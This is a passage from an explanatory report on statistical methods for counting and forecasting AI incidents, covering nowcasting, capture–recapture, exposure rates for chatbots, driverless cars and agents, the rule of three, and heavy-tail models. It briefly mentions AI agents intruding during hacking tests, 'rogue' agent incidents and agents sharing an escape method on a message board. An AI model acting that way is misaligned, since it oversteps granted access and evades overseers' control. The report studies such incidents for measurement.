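Some of the missing incidents are reported later. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page defines reporting lag as the time between an incident and the first published report about it. In the data that Abraham and colleagues used, the average lag for driverless-car incidents was 170 days. The curve they fitted to the lags implies a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports pulls the average up. Incidents involving deepfakes (fake images, audio or video made with AI) were reported sooner. For those after 2021, the median lag was one day, and 97.7% were reported within four months.

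Because of these lags, the latest months in a record look quieter than they really were. A method called nowcasting corrects for this in three steps:

1. Take incidents from months long enough ago that nearly all the reports are in, and calculate what share of them had appeared after one month, two months and so on.
2. For each recent month, look up the share that should have appeared by now.
3. Divide the month's count by that share.

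Suppose that in the past 40% of incidents appeared by the end of the month in which they happened, 70% by the end of the next month and 90% by the end of the month after that. At the start of December, an invented record looks like this:

| Month | Incidents recorded so far | Share expected by now | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 27 | 90% | 30 |
| October | 21 | 70% | 30 |
| November | 12 | 40% | 30 |

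Recorded incidents appear to fall by more than half, but the corrected numbers are flat. The correction also magnifies noise, so one more report in November would raise that month's estimate by 2.5 incidents. Abraham and colleagues let their deepfake correction multiply the latest month's count by up to five, and at that limit each additional report adds five incidents to the estimate.

The method assumes that delays stay the same. If public interest leads journalists to work faster, so that 60% of incidents now appear in the month they happen, the correct estimate for November is 20 instead of 30. Delays can also get longer. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving its agents, including two it rated critical but did not discover or disclose until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Past delays in news coverage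 are a poor guide to incidents that become public only when a company reviews its own records.

A second delay occurs between the first report and the database entry. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used a license-plate reader system to track his wife, almost four years after local news reported it in October 2022. Under the database's definition, the reporting lag ended with that news report, so a correction based only on that lag would miss cases that had been reported but not yet entered.

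### Estimating what no list contains

Nowcasting can only allow for incidents that someone will eventually report. Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many incidents are on neither list. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some fish, tag and release them, and later make a second catch. If the second catch includes a fifth of the tagged fish, it probably includes about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

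Suppose that list A has 60 AI incidents from one year, list B has 40, and 12 incidents are on both. List B contains 12 of list A's 60 incidents, or 20%. If list B also contains 20% of all incidents, then its 40 incidents imply a total of 200:

estimated total = (number on A × number on B) / number on both = (60 × 40) / 12 = 200

The two lists together contain 88 different incidents (60 + 40 − 12), so an estimated 112 are on neither. The uncertainty is large because only 12 incidents are on both lists. A standard version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives a total of 191, with a 95% range of roughly 117 to 265.

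The lists must also use the same definition of an incident, or their overlap means little. If one list records the Hugging Face break-in as one incident and another records each victim separately, someone has to decide which entries match. In the example, missing 4 of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 200 to 300.

A more serious problem is that the method requires the lists to be independent, meaning that an incident on list A is no more likely than any other to be on list B. Lists based on news are not independent, because an incident can appear on either list only if a journalist wrote about it. Suppose again that there were 200 incidents, but journalists covered only 80. List A has 60 of the 80, and list B has 40. Even if the lists' editors choose from the news without seeing each other's work, list B will contain about half of list A's incidents, or 30. The formula then gives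 (60 × 40) / 30 = 80.

The estimate of 80 covers the incidents that were in the news, not all those that occurred. The two lists contain 70 different incidents, so the method accounts for 10 of the 130 that were missing. The other 120 had no chance of being on either list, so the overlap between the lists contains no information about them.

Copying biases the estimate further. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 31 attacks that its maintainers know of only through an incident database. Comparing the two lists would count these attacks as overlap, although the maintainers didn't find them independently. If copying raised the overlap in the example from 30 to 36, the estimate would drop from 80 to 67.

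Specialized lists can cause the opposite error. A list of cyberattacks and a list mostly about deepfakes and driverless cars would share few incidents, so the formula would overestimate the total. Comparing only the cyberattacks in each list would remove most of this bias.

A better comparison would pair a news-based list with one that doesn't depend on journalists, such as insurance claims or reports to regulators. The nonprofit MITRE runs a site where companies can confidentially report attacks on their AI systems, and those reports could serve as the second list for such attacks. The study of securities filings described above doesn't provide one. Chincholikar and Chawla searched the filings only for incidents already in the AI Incident Database, so they could not find any that companies disclosed but the database lacked.

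Even a confidential list would not be fully independent of the news, because the worst incidents are more likely to be on both lists. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Estimating mild and severe incidents separately would reduce the bias but leave very few cases in the severe group, where forecasters most need a count.

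## Turning counts into rates by measuring exposure

The number of AI incidents in a public record is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × chance that an incident enters the record

Suppose people use an AI system 10 million times in a year, it causes 20 incidents per million uses, and a quarter of these incidents are recorded. The record then has 50 entries. If it has 100 the next year, people may have used the system twice as often, each use may have become twice as dangerous, or journalists may have covered twice the share of incidents. Use could even have quadrupled while each use became half as dangerous. As Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, such explanations call for very different policies, but we cannot distinguish between them from a count alone.

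### Comparing two periods

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods and comparing how fast each has grown. The analyst first writes a question with four parts: a subject (who or what is at risk), an opportunity (what exposes them to harm), a risk event (the harm to count) and a timeframe. For driverless cars, the question is how many crashes with injury or property damage occur per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year.

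The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure from the best evidence available. Mengesha and colleagues rank the options in four tiers:

1. Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. A combination of partial sources, such as surveys and company statistics.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. No estimate, if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

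The fourth tier keeps a lack of data from looking like a lack of harm. If the evidence is good enough, dividing the growth in harm by the growth in exposure gives the change in harm per unit of exposure, and each question gets one of four labels:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit of exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per unit of exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

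A steady bias cancels out in this comparison. If a record captures 10% of incidents in both years, the growth it shows is correct even though both totals are far too low. A burst of interest like the one after the Hugging Face break-in would distort the comparison. The labels also give only a direction, while forecasting a rate requires knowing its level, which even a steady bias distorts.

### Chatbots and self-harm

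Mengesha and colleagues' main example concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. These conversations are the exposure. The harm is the number in which the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. No public source counts either, so the researchers combined several proxies:

- ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025.
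- About 18% of its users were in the United States.
- Its share of web traffic to the main AI platforms was between 60% and 75%.
- OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
- In OpenAI's tests, the default model's responses to difficult conversations about self-harm were "undesired" about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

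For January 2024, the first three figures give 140 million × 0.18 / 0.75, or about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots. Taking 0.15% of them gives about 50,000 people having relevant conversations each week. Repeating this for every month and applying the share of undesired responses produces the yearly totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
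| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Total harm grew while harm per conversation fell by almost half, so the label is "Mitigating". News records alone would have given a different impression, because matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12. Only six of the 12 were about individual people, and the others covered safety tests or general patterns.

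The drop from 60% to 33% comes almost entirely from OpenAI's test results. The researchers divided harmful conversations by relevant ones, so an error in the number of users largely cancels out, but an error in the test percentages does not. The tests used challenging conversations, so chatbots may fail less often in ordinary ones, which would make the totals of 2.4 and 4 million too high. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that it could therefore miss worse results among teenagers, who feature in most of the high-profile suicide cases, and on the companion platforms popular with them. Harmful responses are also far more common than deaths, so the result is little help in estimating the rate of serious incidents if the threshold is one death.

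To express their uncertainty, the researchers gave each harm estimate a 95% range from half to double its value, and each exposure estimate a range from two-thirds to 1.5 times its value. They drew many random values from these ranges and classified each draw. The resulting weights were 58.6% for "Mitigating", 9.8% for "Escalating" and 31.6% for "Unclassifiable".

With these ranges, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. The 58.6% is not the probability that it fell, because the method deliberately moves weight to "Unclassifiable" when the draws differ in direction. The ranges are rough judgments, and the simulation draws harm and exposure independently even though one is a multiple of the other.

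### Crashes per million miles

Driverless cars are the best-measured kind of AI system, because companies must report crashes and miles driven are a natural unit of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025 in the records of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. They estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The mileage is less reliable than the crash count because it comes from interpolating a trade association's annual estimates and scaling up totals announced by Waymo, the largest operator.

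Abraham and colleagues used California's mandatory mileage reports for December 2020 to November 2024 and found that the monthly number of incidents was nearly flat while the number per million miles fell by an average of 0.023 per month. They attribute the incidents to growth in driving rather than growing danger. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), meaning that if the true rate had no trend, chance alone would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time.

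The evidence on serious crashes is stronger. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. They had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo puts the difference at 95%, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 crashes where average human drivers would have had 58. A 95% Poisson interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a rate of 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. The data show that Waymo's rate is well below the human one, but its actual level is uncertain by a factor of 14.

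With so few events, one decision about what to count can noticeably change the rate. Waymo includes a crash in this category only if a police report lists a death or an incapacitating injury, and it marks the crash "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a filing about a June 2026 crash in Scottsdale, Arizona, in which an SUV rear-ended a Waymo car stopped at a red light and the SUV's driver was seriously injured. Adding this crash would raise the rate by a third if it is not already among the three. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so not all the crashes in its figures are AI incidents.

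Miles also differ in how dangerous they are. The human rate for these crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. A company that moved its cars from San Francisco to Phoenix would probably see its rate fall even if the cars were no safer. Waymo adjusts for this by weighting the human rates according to where its own cars drive. Analysts have also raised the limitation that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026).

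The two rates must also count the same kind of event. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would understate the human rate by over 40%.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large reduction, from 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers to 1.28 for Waymo's cars over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Waymo's own data on crashes with any reported injury, San Francisco has the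 largest reduction of the five areas, at 90%. Both analyses could be right, since they count different sets of crashes, but the size of the reduction depends on which crashes are counted and what they are compared with.

A falling rate does not rule out a defect. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, another driverless-car company, after identifying 16 crashes. Avride replied that its incidents had steadily fallen relative to its mileage. In August it recalled 223 vehicles because their software could make them change lanes without yielding, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

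### The rule of three

Waymo's cars had no crashes with a serious injury or death in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. It is better to estimate how high the true rate could be without making this record surprising, because dividing zero by the mileage gives a rate of zero, which is too optimistic.

If the chance of an event in one trial is p, the chance of no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

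(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. Any higher value of p would give the clean record less than a 5% chance. Treating each mile as a trial gives the following bounds for the three areas:

| Area | Miles driven | Crashes expected at the human rate | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
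|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles bound is well below the human rate. The Austin bound is only slightly below it, and a two-sided 95% interval, which replaces the 3 with 3.7, would raise the Austin bound to 0.18. The Atlanta record provides very little evidence, because average human drivers would have about a 15% chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash.

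In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to deaths. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 1.09 × 100 million) without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would need about 12.5 years. Fleets have since grown far larger. Waymo (2026) had data on just over 220 million miles through March 2026, about 50 million more than three months earlier.

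Waymo's total is now close to the required 275 million miles, but that requirement assumes no deaths. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles, and two to 578 million. Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, saying it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The national death rate also covers freeways and rural roads, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

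Kalra and Paddock's better-known figure of 8.8 billion miles is for a harder task, measuring the death rate to within 20%. With x events, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the rate. Reducing it to 0.2 requires 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes as inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The paper instead proposes upper limits for records with zero to ten fatal crashes.

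For many AI incidents, time is the only available measure of exposure. If a certain kind of serious incident has not happened in four years, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its rate of 3/4 = 0.75 per year, so the record is compatible with a return period of 16 months.

### Updating on one or two incidents

The rule of three uses only the record itself. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that any developer would take precautions that justify some confidence in a vehicle before it is on the road. It argues that the better question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. It also warns that the calculation assumes constant conditions, which are rare. Waymo's rates, for example, combine many versions of its software.

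Bayesian updating is a way to combine earlier beliefs with a short record. For a Poisson process, the convenient choice is to describe the forecaster's beliefs about the rate with a gamma distribution. It has two parameters, a and b, which work like a past record of a events in b units of exposure. Its mean is a/b, and its density is proportional to

rate^(a − 1) × exp(−b × rate)

The Poisson chance of seeing k events in t further units of exposure is proportional to

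rate^k × exp(−t × rate)

Multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + t in place of b, so the forecaster adds the new events to the old ones and the new exposure to the old exposure. The updated mean is (a + k) / (b + t).

Suppose a forecaster expects AI incidents with at least 100 deaths at a rate of 0.05 per year, but gives this belief only as much weight as a record of one event in 20 years. Then a = 1 and b = 20, and the chance of at least one such incident in the next five years is 20%. Five years later, the forecast depends on what has happened:

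| Incidents in the five years | Updated mean rate per year | 95% range for the rate | Chance of at least one in the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.15 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.22 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.29 | 42% |

How much the two incidents change the estimate depends heavily on how confident the forecaster was at the start. A more confident forecaster might start with a = 4 and b = 80, which also has a mean of 0.05. Two incidents would raise this forecaster's estimate only to 6/85, or 0.07. A less confident forecaster, with a = 0.5 and b = 10, would go to 2.5/15, or 0.17. All three forecasters started with the same mean and saw the same two incidents, but the highest estimate is now more than twice the lowest.

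The update also assumes independent events, so the attack on Hugging Face should enter it as one incident, not 700.

### Exposure for AI agents

Software agents have no obvious equivalent of a mile. Santoro describes the same difficulty in healthcare, where exposure could be counted in AI model outputs, in decisions that doctors make after seeing an AI recommendation, or in patient encounters in which an AI system is active. A single hospital stay can involve hundreds of outputs, so the same harm would produce very different rates depending on the unit.

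For agents, the candidates include tasks, hours of running time and individual actions such as sending an email or running a command. The choice can reverse a trend. Suppose agents do 1 million tasks in one year, averaging six minutes each, and cause 10 incidents. The next year they do 2 million tasks, averaging an hour each, and cause 40:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million tasks | 10 | 20 |
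| Incidents per million hours | 100 | 20 |

The rate per task doubles, but the rate per hour falls by 80%. The better unit is the one for which doubling the exposure would double the expected number of incidents, all else equal. Running time seems better than the number of tasks, because a longer task has more chances for something to go wrong. But an agent that can only read files cannot delete them, however long it runs, so hours spent with permission to alter real systems would probably be a better measure than total running time.

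Anthropic's review of its hacking tests partly accounted for exposure by counting only runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of these 141,006 runs involved an intrusion, or about 43 per million. Including runs with no route to the internet would have lowered the rate without making the models safer. The rate applies only to hacking tests, so ordinary tasks would need their own count.

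Even a well-chosen unit may not work when agents cooperate. If agents can share a method of escape, as OpenAI's agents could on their message board, doubling the number of agents could more than double the expected harm. The rate per agent would then rise as the number of agents grew.

AI companies can count tasks and hours on their own servers, but outsiders usually see only how many organizations have adopted a product. Santoro gives hiring as an example. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences.

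### Misuse and other unmeasured exposure

Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify three of their cases, including wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken facial-recognition matches. Civil-liberties lawyers had documented two such arrests a year from 2022 to 2024, but local police forces do not systematically report how often they use the technology. The researchers could estimate only the share of jurisdictions that use it, which was 20% in 2020 according to a survey. Extrapolating to 2025 gave a range of 25% to 56%.

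The other two cases involved deliberate misuse, where the problem is worse because, as they write, "attackers declare nothing". In data from the telecommunications company Verizon, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 between two consecutive years, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's entries did not give the size of the firm, so it was unclear even whether harm was rising or falling. Measuring exposure would mean counting attempted attacks, but firms often have no reason to disclose failed ones.

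The third case was investment scams that use deepfakes. Complaints to the FBI about all investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that fewer than 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organization. Nobody knows how many people the scammers approached. Dividing the complaints by the 249 million American adults who use the internet would give a rate with the same trend as the raw count, because that number has barely changed since 2023.

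Abraham and colleagues tried a different proxy for deepfakes, based on stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and star projects to bookmark them or show approval. The researchers added up the stars of eight deepfake tools and halved each star's weight every 24 months to estimate how many people still had the tools. This measure at least grows as the tools spread. But a star does not show that anyone used a tool, let alone for fraud, and the measure misses commercial deepfake services.

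AI companies can look for misuse in their own logs. Verizon's 2026 report used Anthropic data on 793 malicious users or groups that the company had confirmed over a year. Such counts include only attackers a company catches, so they rise when detection improves, and they leave out anyone using an open model on a private computer.

Counting targets instead of attacks, and estimating breaches per firm per year, may be more practical. This rate combines how often attackers try with how often they succeed, so it can't show whether AI has made each attack more dangerous. An insurer can still use it to price a one-year policy, since the expected payout depends on losses per insured firm. The rate is less dependable over longer periods, because attackers can multiply their attempts while the number of firms stays the same.

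## Estimating incidents larger than any on record

The rule of three gives the same upper bound for every event that has never happened, whether a $1 billion AI incident or a $100 billion one. To estimate a separate rate for each, a forecaster needs the sizes of past incidents. If losses above $100 million are a tenth as common as losses above $10 million, the same ratio may hold for each further tenfold increase in losses.

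Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that extrapolates from the largest observations to larger ones not yet seen. *Bridging Heavy Tails and Artificial Intelligence* (De Carvalho and Richards, 2026) traces it to work by Fisher and Tippett in roughly the 1920s and 1930s.

### Yearly maxima and peaks over a threshold

The older method uses only the largest loss of each year. If that loss is the maximum of a great many independent losses, its distribution should come close to the generalized extreme value distribution:

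P(largest loss of the year ≤ y) = exp(−[1 + shape × (y − location) / scale]^(−1/shape))

The location is roughly the size of a typical yearly maximum, and the scale measures how much the maxima vary. The shape determines how quickly larger losses become less likely. Gumbel's method for floods is the special case in which the shape is zero. After fitting the three numbers to the record, the forecaster calculates the 100-year level, which is the size that a year's largest loss has a 1% chance of exceeding.

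Ten years of records supply only ten maxima. The method also discards the second-largest loss of a bad year, even if it was bigger than anything in the other nine. The "peaks over a threshold" method instead keeps every loss above a chosen threshold. If the threshold is high enough, these losses should approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(loss > y, given that it exceeds the threshold) = [1 + shape × (y − threshold) / scale]^(−1/shape)

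The shape means the same thing in both formulas:

| Shape | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | There is a largest possible loss |
| 0 | The chance falls exponentially with size |
| Above 0, below 0.5 | No largest possible loss, but a finite mean and variance |
| 0.5 to just below 1 | A finite mean but an infinite variance |
| 1 or more | An infinite mean |

A heavy tail is one in which very large events are common enough to dominate total harm. If the shape is positive, making an already large loss ten times larger divides its chance by about 10^(1/shape). The divisor is 100 if the shape is 0.5 but only 10 if the shape is 1. In the second case, losses of around $1 billion are a tenth as common as losses of around $100 million but ten times as large, so both groups add the same amount to the expected loss. Every larger group also adds that amount, so the expected loss is infinite if there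 is no largest possible loss. Real losses do have a limit, so in practice an infinite mean implies that the average of past losses is a poor guide to the future. That average will usually be too low, then jump when the next huge loss occurs.

The return level follows from the generalized Pareto formula in two steps. The yearly rate of losses above y is the number of threshold exceedances per year times the chance that an exceedance is larger than y. Setting this rate equal to one divided by the return period and solving for y gives:

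return level = threshold + (scale / shape) × [(return period × yearly exceedances)^shape − 1]

Suppose four AI incidents a year cost more than the $10 million threshold, and the scale is also $10 million. If the shape is 0.5, the 1-in-100-year loss is 10 + 20 × (400^0.5 − 1), or $390 million. If the shape is 1, the loss is 10 + 10 × (400 − 1), or $4 billion. If the shape is 0, the formula becomes threshold + scale × ln(return period × yearly exceedances).

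| Return period | Shape 0 | Shape 0.5 | Shape 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $24 million | $30 million | $40 million |
| 10 years | $47 million | $116 million | $400 million |
| 100 years | $70 million | $390 million | $4 billion |

The two methods are consistent with each other. If the exceedances form a Poisson process and the shape is 0.5, each year's largest loss follows a generalized extreme value distribution with the same shape, a location of $30 million and a scale of $20 million.

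### Why a short record cannot settle the shape

In this invented case, a five-year record would contain about 20 losses above $10 million. The expected number above each larger size is:

| Size of loss | Shape 0.5 | Shape 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $20 million | 8.9 | 10 |
| Above $50 million | 2.2 | 4 |
| Above $100 million | 0.7 | 2 |
| Above $1 billion | 0.008 | 0.2 |

Most of the losses look much the same whether the shape is 0.5 or 1, so the evidence about the shape comes from the largest two or three. The chance of no loss above $100 million in five years is 52% if the shape is 0.5 and 14% if it is 1. Five years without such a loss therefore favor the lower shape by a factor of less than four, while the 100-year losses under the two shapes differ by a factor of ten.

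For large samples, the standard error of the estimated shape is about (1 + shape) / √n, where n is the number of losses above the threshold. Ten years would provide about 40 losses. If the estimate were 0.5, its standard error would be 0.24 and its 95% range would run from about 0.04 to 0.96. Even with the scale known exactly, the 100-year loss could be anywhere from about $80 million to over $3 billion. Narrowing the range to 0.25 on either side of the estimate would take about 138 losses, or 35 years at the same rate, and few of the AI systems behind the early losses would still be in use by then.

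A lower threshold would include more losses, but the formula might not fit the smaller ones. In practice, the choice of threshold has changed estimates by more than a factor of ten.

### Terrorist attacks

The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed 2,749 people in New York, more than five times as many as the next-largest attack in a database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how likely at least one attack of that size had been over those 40 years. They removed 9/11 from the data and fitted a power law to attacks with at least 10 deaths. A power law is a special case of the generalized Pareto distribution:

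P(deaths > x) = (x / threshold)^(−1/shape)

The best fit corresponds to a shape parameter of 0.71. Under this fit, an attack with at least 10 deaths has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of killing at least 2,749 people. The database has 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths, so the chance that at least one reaches this size is 1 − exp(−994 / 2,600), or about 32%.

To allow for uncertainty, Clauset and Woodard resampled the data 10,000 times with replacement and fitted each sample. The average probability was 30%. It rose to 35% when they also let the threshold vary, with a 90% range of 18% to 67%. Two other curves fitted the data about equally well and gave 19% and 11%. They concluded that an attack as large as 9/11 was not a statistical outlier.

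The journal published several comments with the paper. Reich and Porter (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, fitted the full generalized Pareto distribution to the same data and got very different answers depending on the threshold:

| Threshold (deaths) | Attacks above it | Estimated shape | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack |
|---|---|---|---|
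| 10 | 853 | 0.56 | 8.9% |
| 50 | 102 | 0.34 | 1% |
| 100 | 33 | −0.03 | Close to 0 |

If the generalized Pareto distribution fits, the average amount by which events exceed a threshold should follow a straight line as the threshold rises. Using this standard check, Reich and Porter found that a threshold of 10 deaths was too low and that 100 was clearly high enough. But the higher threshold left only 33 attacks, so the shape parameter was uncertain, with a 90% range from −0.45 to 0.25.

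Mohler (2013) found a similar problem among attacks with explosives. A single power law fitted to all of them implied a 37% chance of a 9/11-sized attack. A separate fit to the 43 deadliest, those with more than 80 deaths, cut the chance to about 4%. Clauset and Woodard had chosen their threshold to minimize the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data, measured as a share of all attacks above the threshold. The 43 deadliest attacks are such a small share that the curve can fit them badly while the largest gap stays small.

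The stated ranges can also be too narrow. In another comment, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on simulated data for which they knew the true probability. In two of six set-ups, ranges that should have contained it 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time.

Clauset and Woodard's *Rejoinder* (2014) favors the power law when the data do not show which curve is right, because it was the only one with a published explanation of why large attacks should follow it. In one such explanation, the number of people a plot can kill grows exponentially with planning time, while the chance that the police have not discovered it shrinks exponentially. Together, these produce a power law.

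Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack anywhere in the world from 2012 to 2021. Their estimate was 4% to 12% if the number of deadly attacks fell to 400 a year, 19% to 46% if it stayed at about 2,000, and 64% to 94% if it rose to 10,000. As Mohler pointed out, uncertainty about the number of attacks mattered more than the choice of curve.

No single attack in those years killed as many people as 9/11. That was the more likely outcome in the first two scenarios, so it is weak evidence about the forecast. Attacks with over 1,000 deaths are a better test. The Islamic State killed more than 1,000 captured Iraqi cadets at Camp Speicher in June 2014, and the Hamas-led attack on Israel in October 2023 killed about 1,200 people. Mohler had predicted 1,000 to 3,000 attacks with at least 10 deaths for 2012 to 2021, and a shape of 0.71 implies that about two to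 five of these would kill over 1,000. Under Reich and Porter's best fit for attacks above 100 deaths, only about 1 in 50,000 would be that large. These attacks are therefore strong evidence against that fit, but much weaker evidence against a shape of 0.25, the top of its range.

### Nuclear accidents

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled 174 accidents at nuclear power plants and related facilities from 1946 to 2014. They included any unintentional event that killed someone or did at least $50,000 in damage, and they counted each death as a loss of $6 million. Because smaller accidents often went unreported, they fitted the tail of the loss distribution only to losses above $20 million.

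From the 1970s on, the rate of such accidents fell to about 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, or roughly one a year worldwide. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the median loss above the threshold dropped from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail became much heavier. The fit to accidents after 1980 corresponds to a shape of 1.8, so the mean is infinite. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for about 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents.

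An insurer cannot set a premium from an infinite mean, so Wheatley and colleagues also calculated the expected loss with a cap on the cost of the largest accident. The expected loss is about $1.5 billion a year if the cap equals the cost of Fukushima, and about $5.5 billion a year if the cap is ten times higher. The data do not show where the cap should be, because the losses do not cluster near a maximum.

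Wheatley and colleagues estimated that a loss at least as large as Fukushima's occurs once every 75 years on average, one at least as large as Chernobyl's every 40 years, and one at least as large as Three Mile Island's every 15 years. By the Poisson formula, the chance of at least one such loss reaches 50% after about 50, 27 and 10 years, respectively. These figures assume an even heavier tail for losses above $1.1 billion, which they estimated from only five accidents. They put the loss that the industry has a 1% chance of exceeding in a year at between $54 billion and $332 billion, depending on the rate and tail they used.

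Some nuclear experts reject this kind of calculation. They argue that every reactor is different and that the industry fixes the flaw behind each accident, so past accidents are not representative of future ones. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers find stable patterns in losses even though their customers learn from accidents. In their data, loss sizes in the 1980s were statistically indistinguishable from those in 1990–2014, despite the changes that followed Chernobyl.

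No accident caused a loss on the scale of Three Mile Island in the ten-year period that ended in April 2025. Russia's seizure of the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine in 2022 led to the shutdown of six reactors, but it doesn't count because the definition covers only unintentional events. Under the model, there was a 50% chance of no such accident, so its absence is very weak evidence against the model. The estimates for Chernobyl and Fukushima will take decades to test.

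### Data breaches

Data breaches are closer to AI incidents, since they involve software, attackers and companies with reasons to keep quiet. In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches and the Erosion of Privacy*, Spencer Wheatley, Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette (2016) studied breaches from 2000 through 2015. They found an extremely heavy tail, with a shape parameter that rose from about 1.8 in 2007 to 2.7 in 2015. But they also found a cap of about 200 million records per breach, and they expected that cap to grow by half over the next five years.

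Two disclosures by Yahoo disproved the cap within a year. In September 2016 the company disclosed that hackers had stolen data from at least 500 million accounts in 2014, and in December it disclosed a 2013 theft that turned out to involve all 3 billion of its accounts. Both thefts fell within the period of the study, so the apparent cap was only the size of the largest breach that anyone had reported. The same error could easily happen with AI incidents that companies discover only when they search old logs.

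### What AI records allow

AI records contain very few high-severity incidents from which to estimate the tail. In the study that compared driverless-car incidents with California's collision reports, Abraham and colleagues also looked at the severity of their 75 incidents, of which 33 were rated "negligible", 39 "minor", 3 "substantial" and none "severe". If the three "substantial" incidents were losses above a threshold, the formula for the standard error would give about 0.9 for a shape parameter of 0.5. Even that is optimistic, because the formula assumes a large sample.

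The ratings also measure the wrong thing, because they come from a field on national-security impact. Neither the 2016 Tesla Autopilot death nor the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car counts as "severe". The three "substantial" incidents were the Waze wildfire case, the allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software, and the Cruise crash in which a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. Abraham and colleagues converted the categories to numbers by giving them weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50, so a tail fitted to these numbers would mostly reflect the choice of weights.

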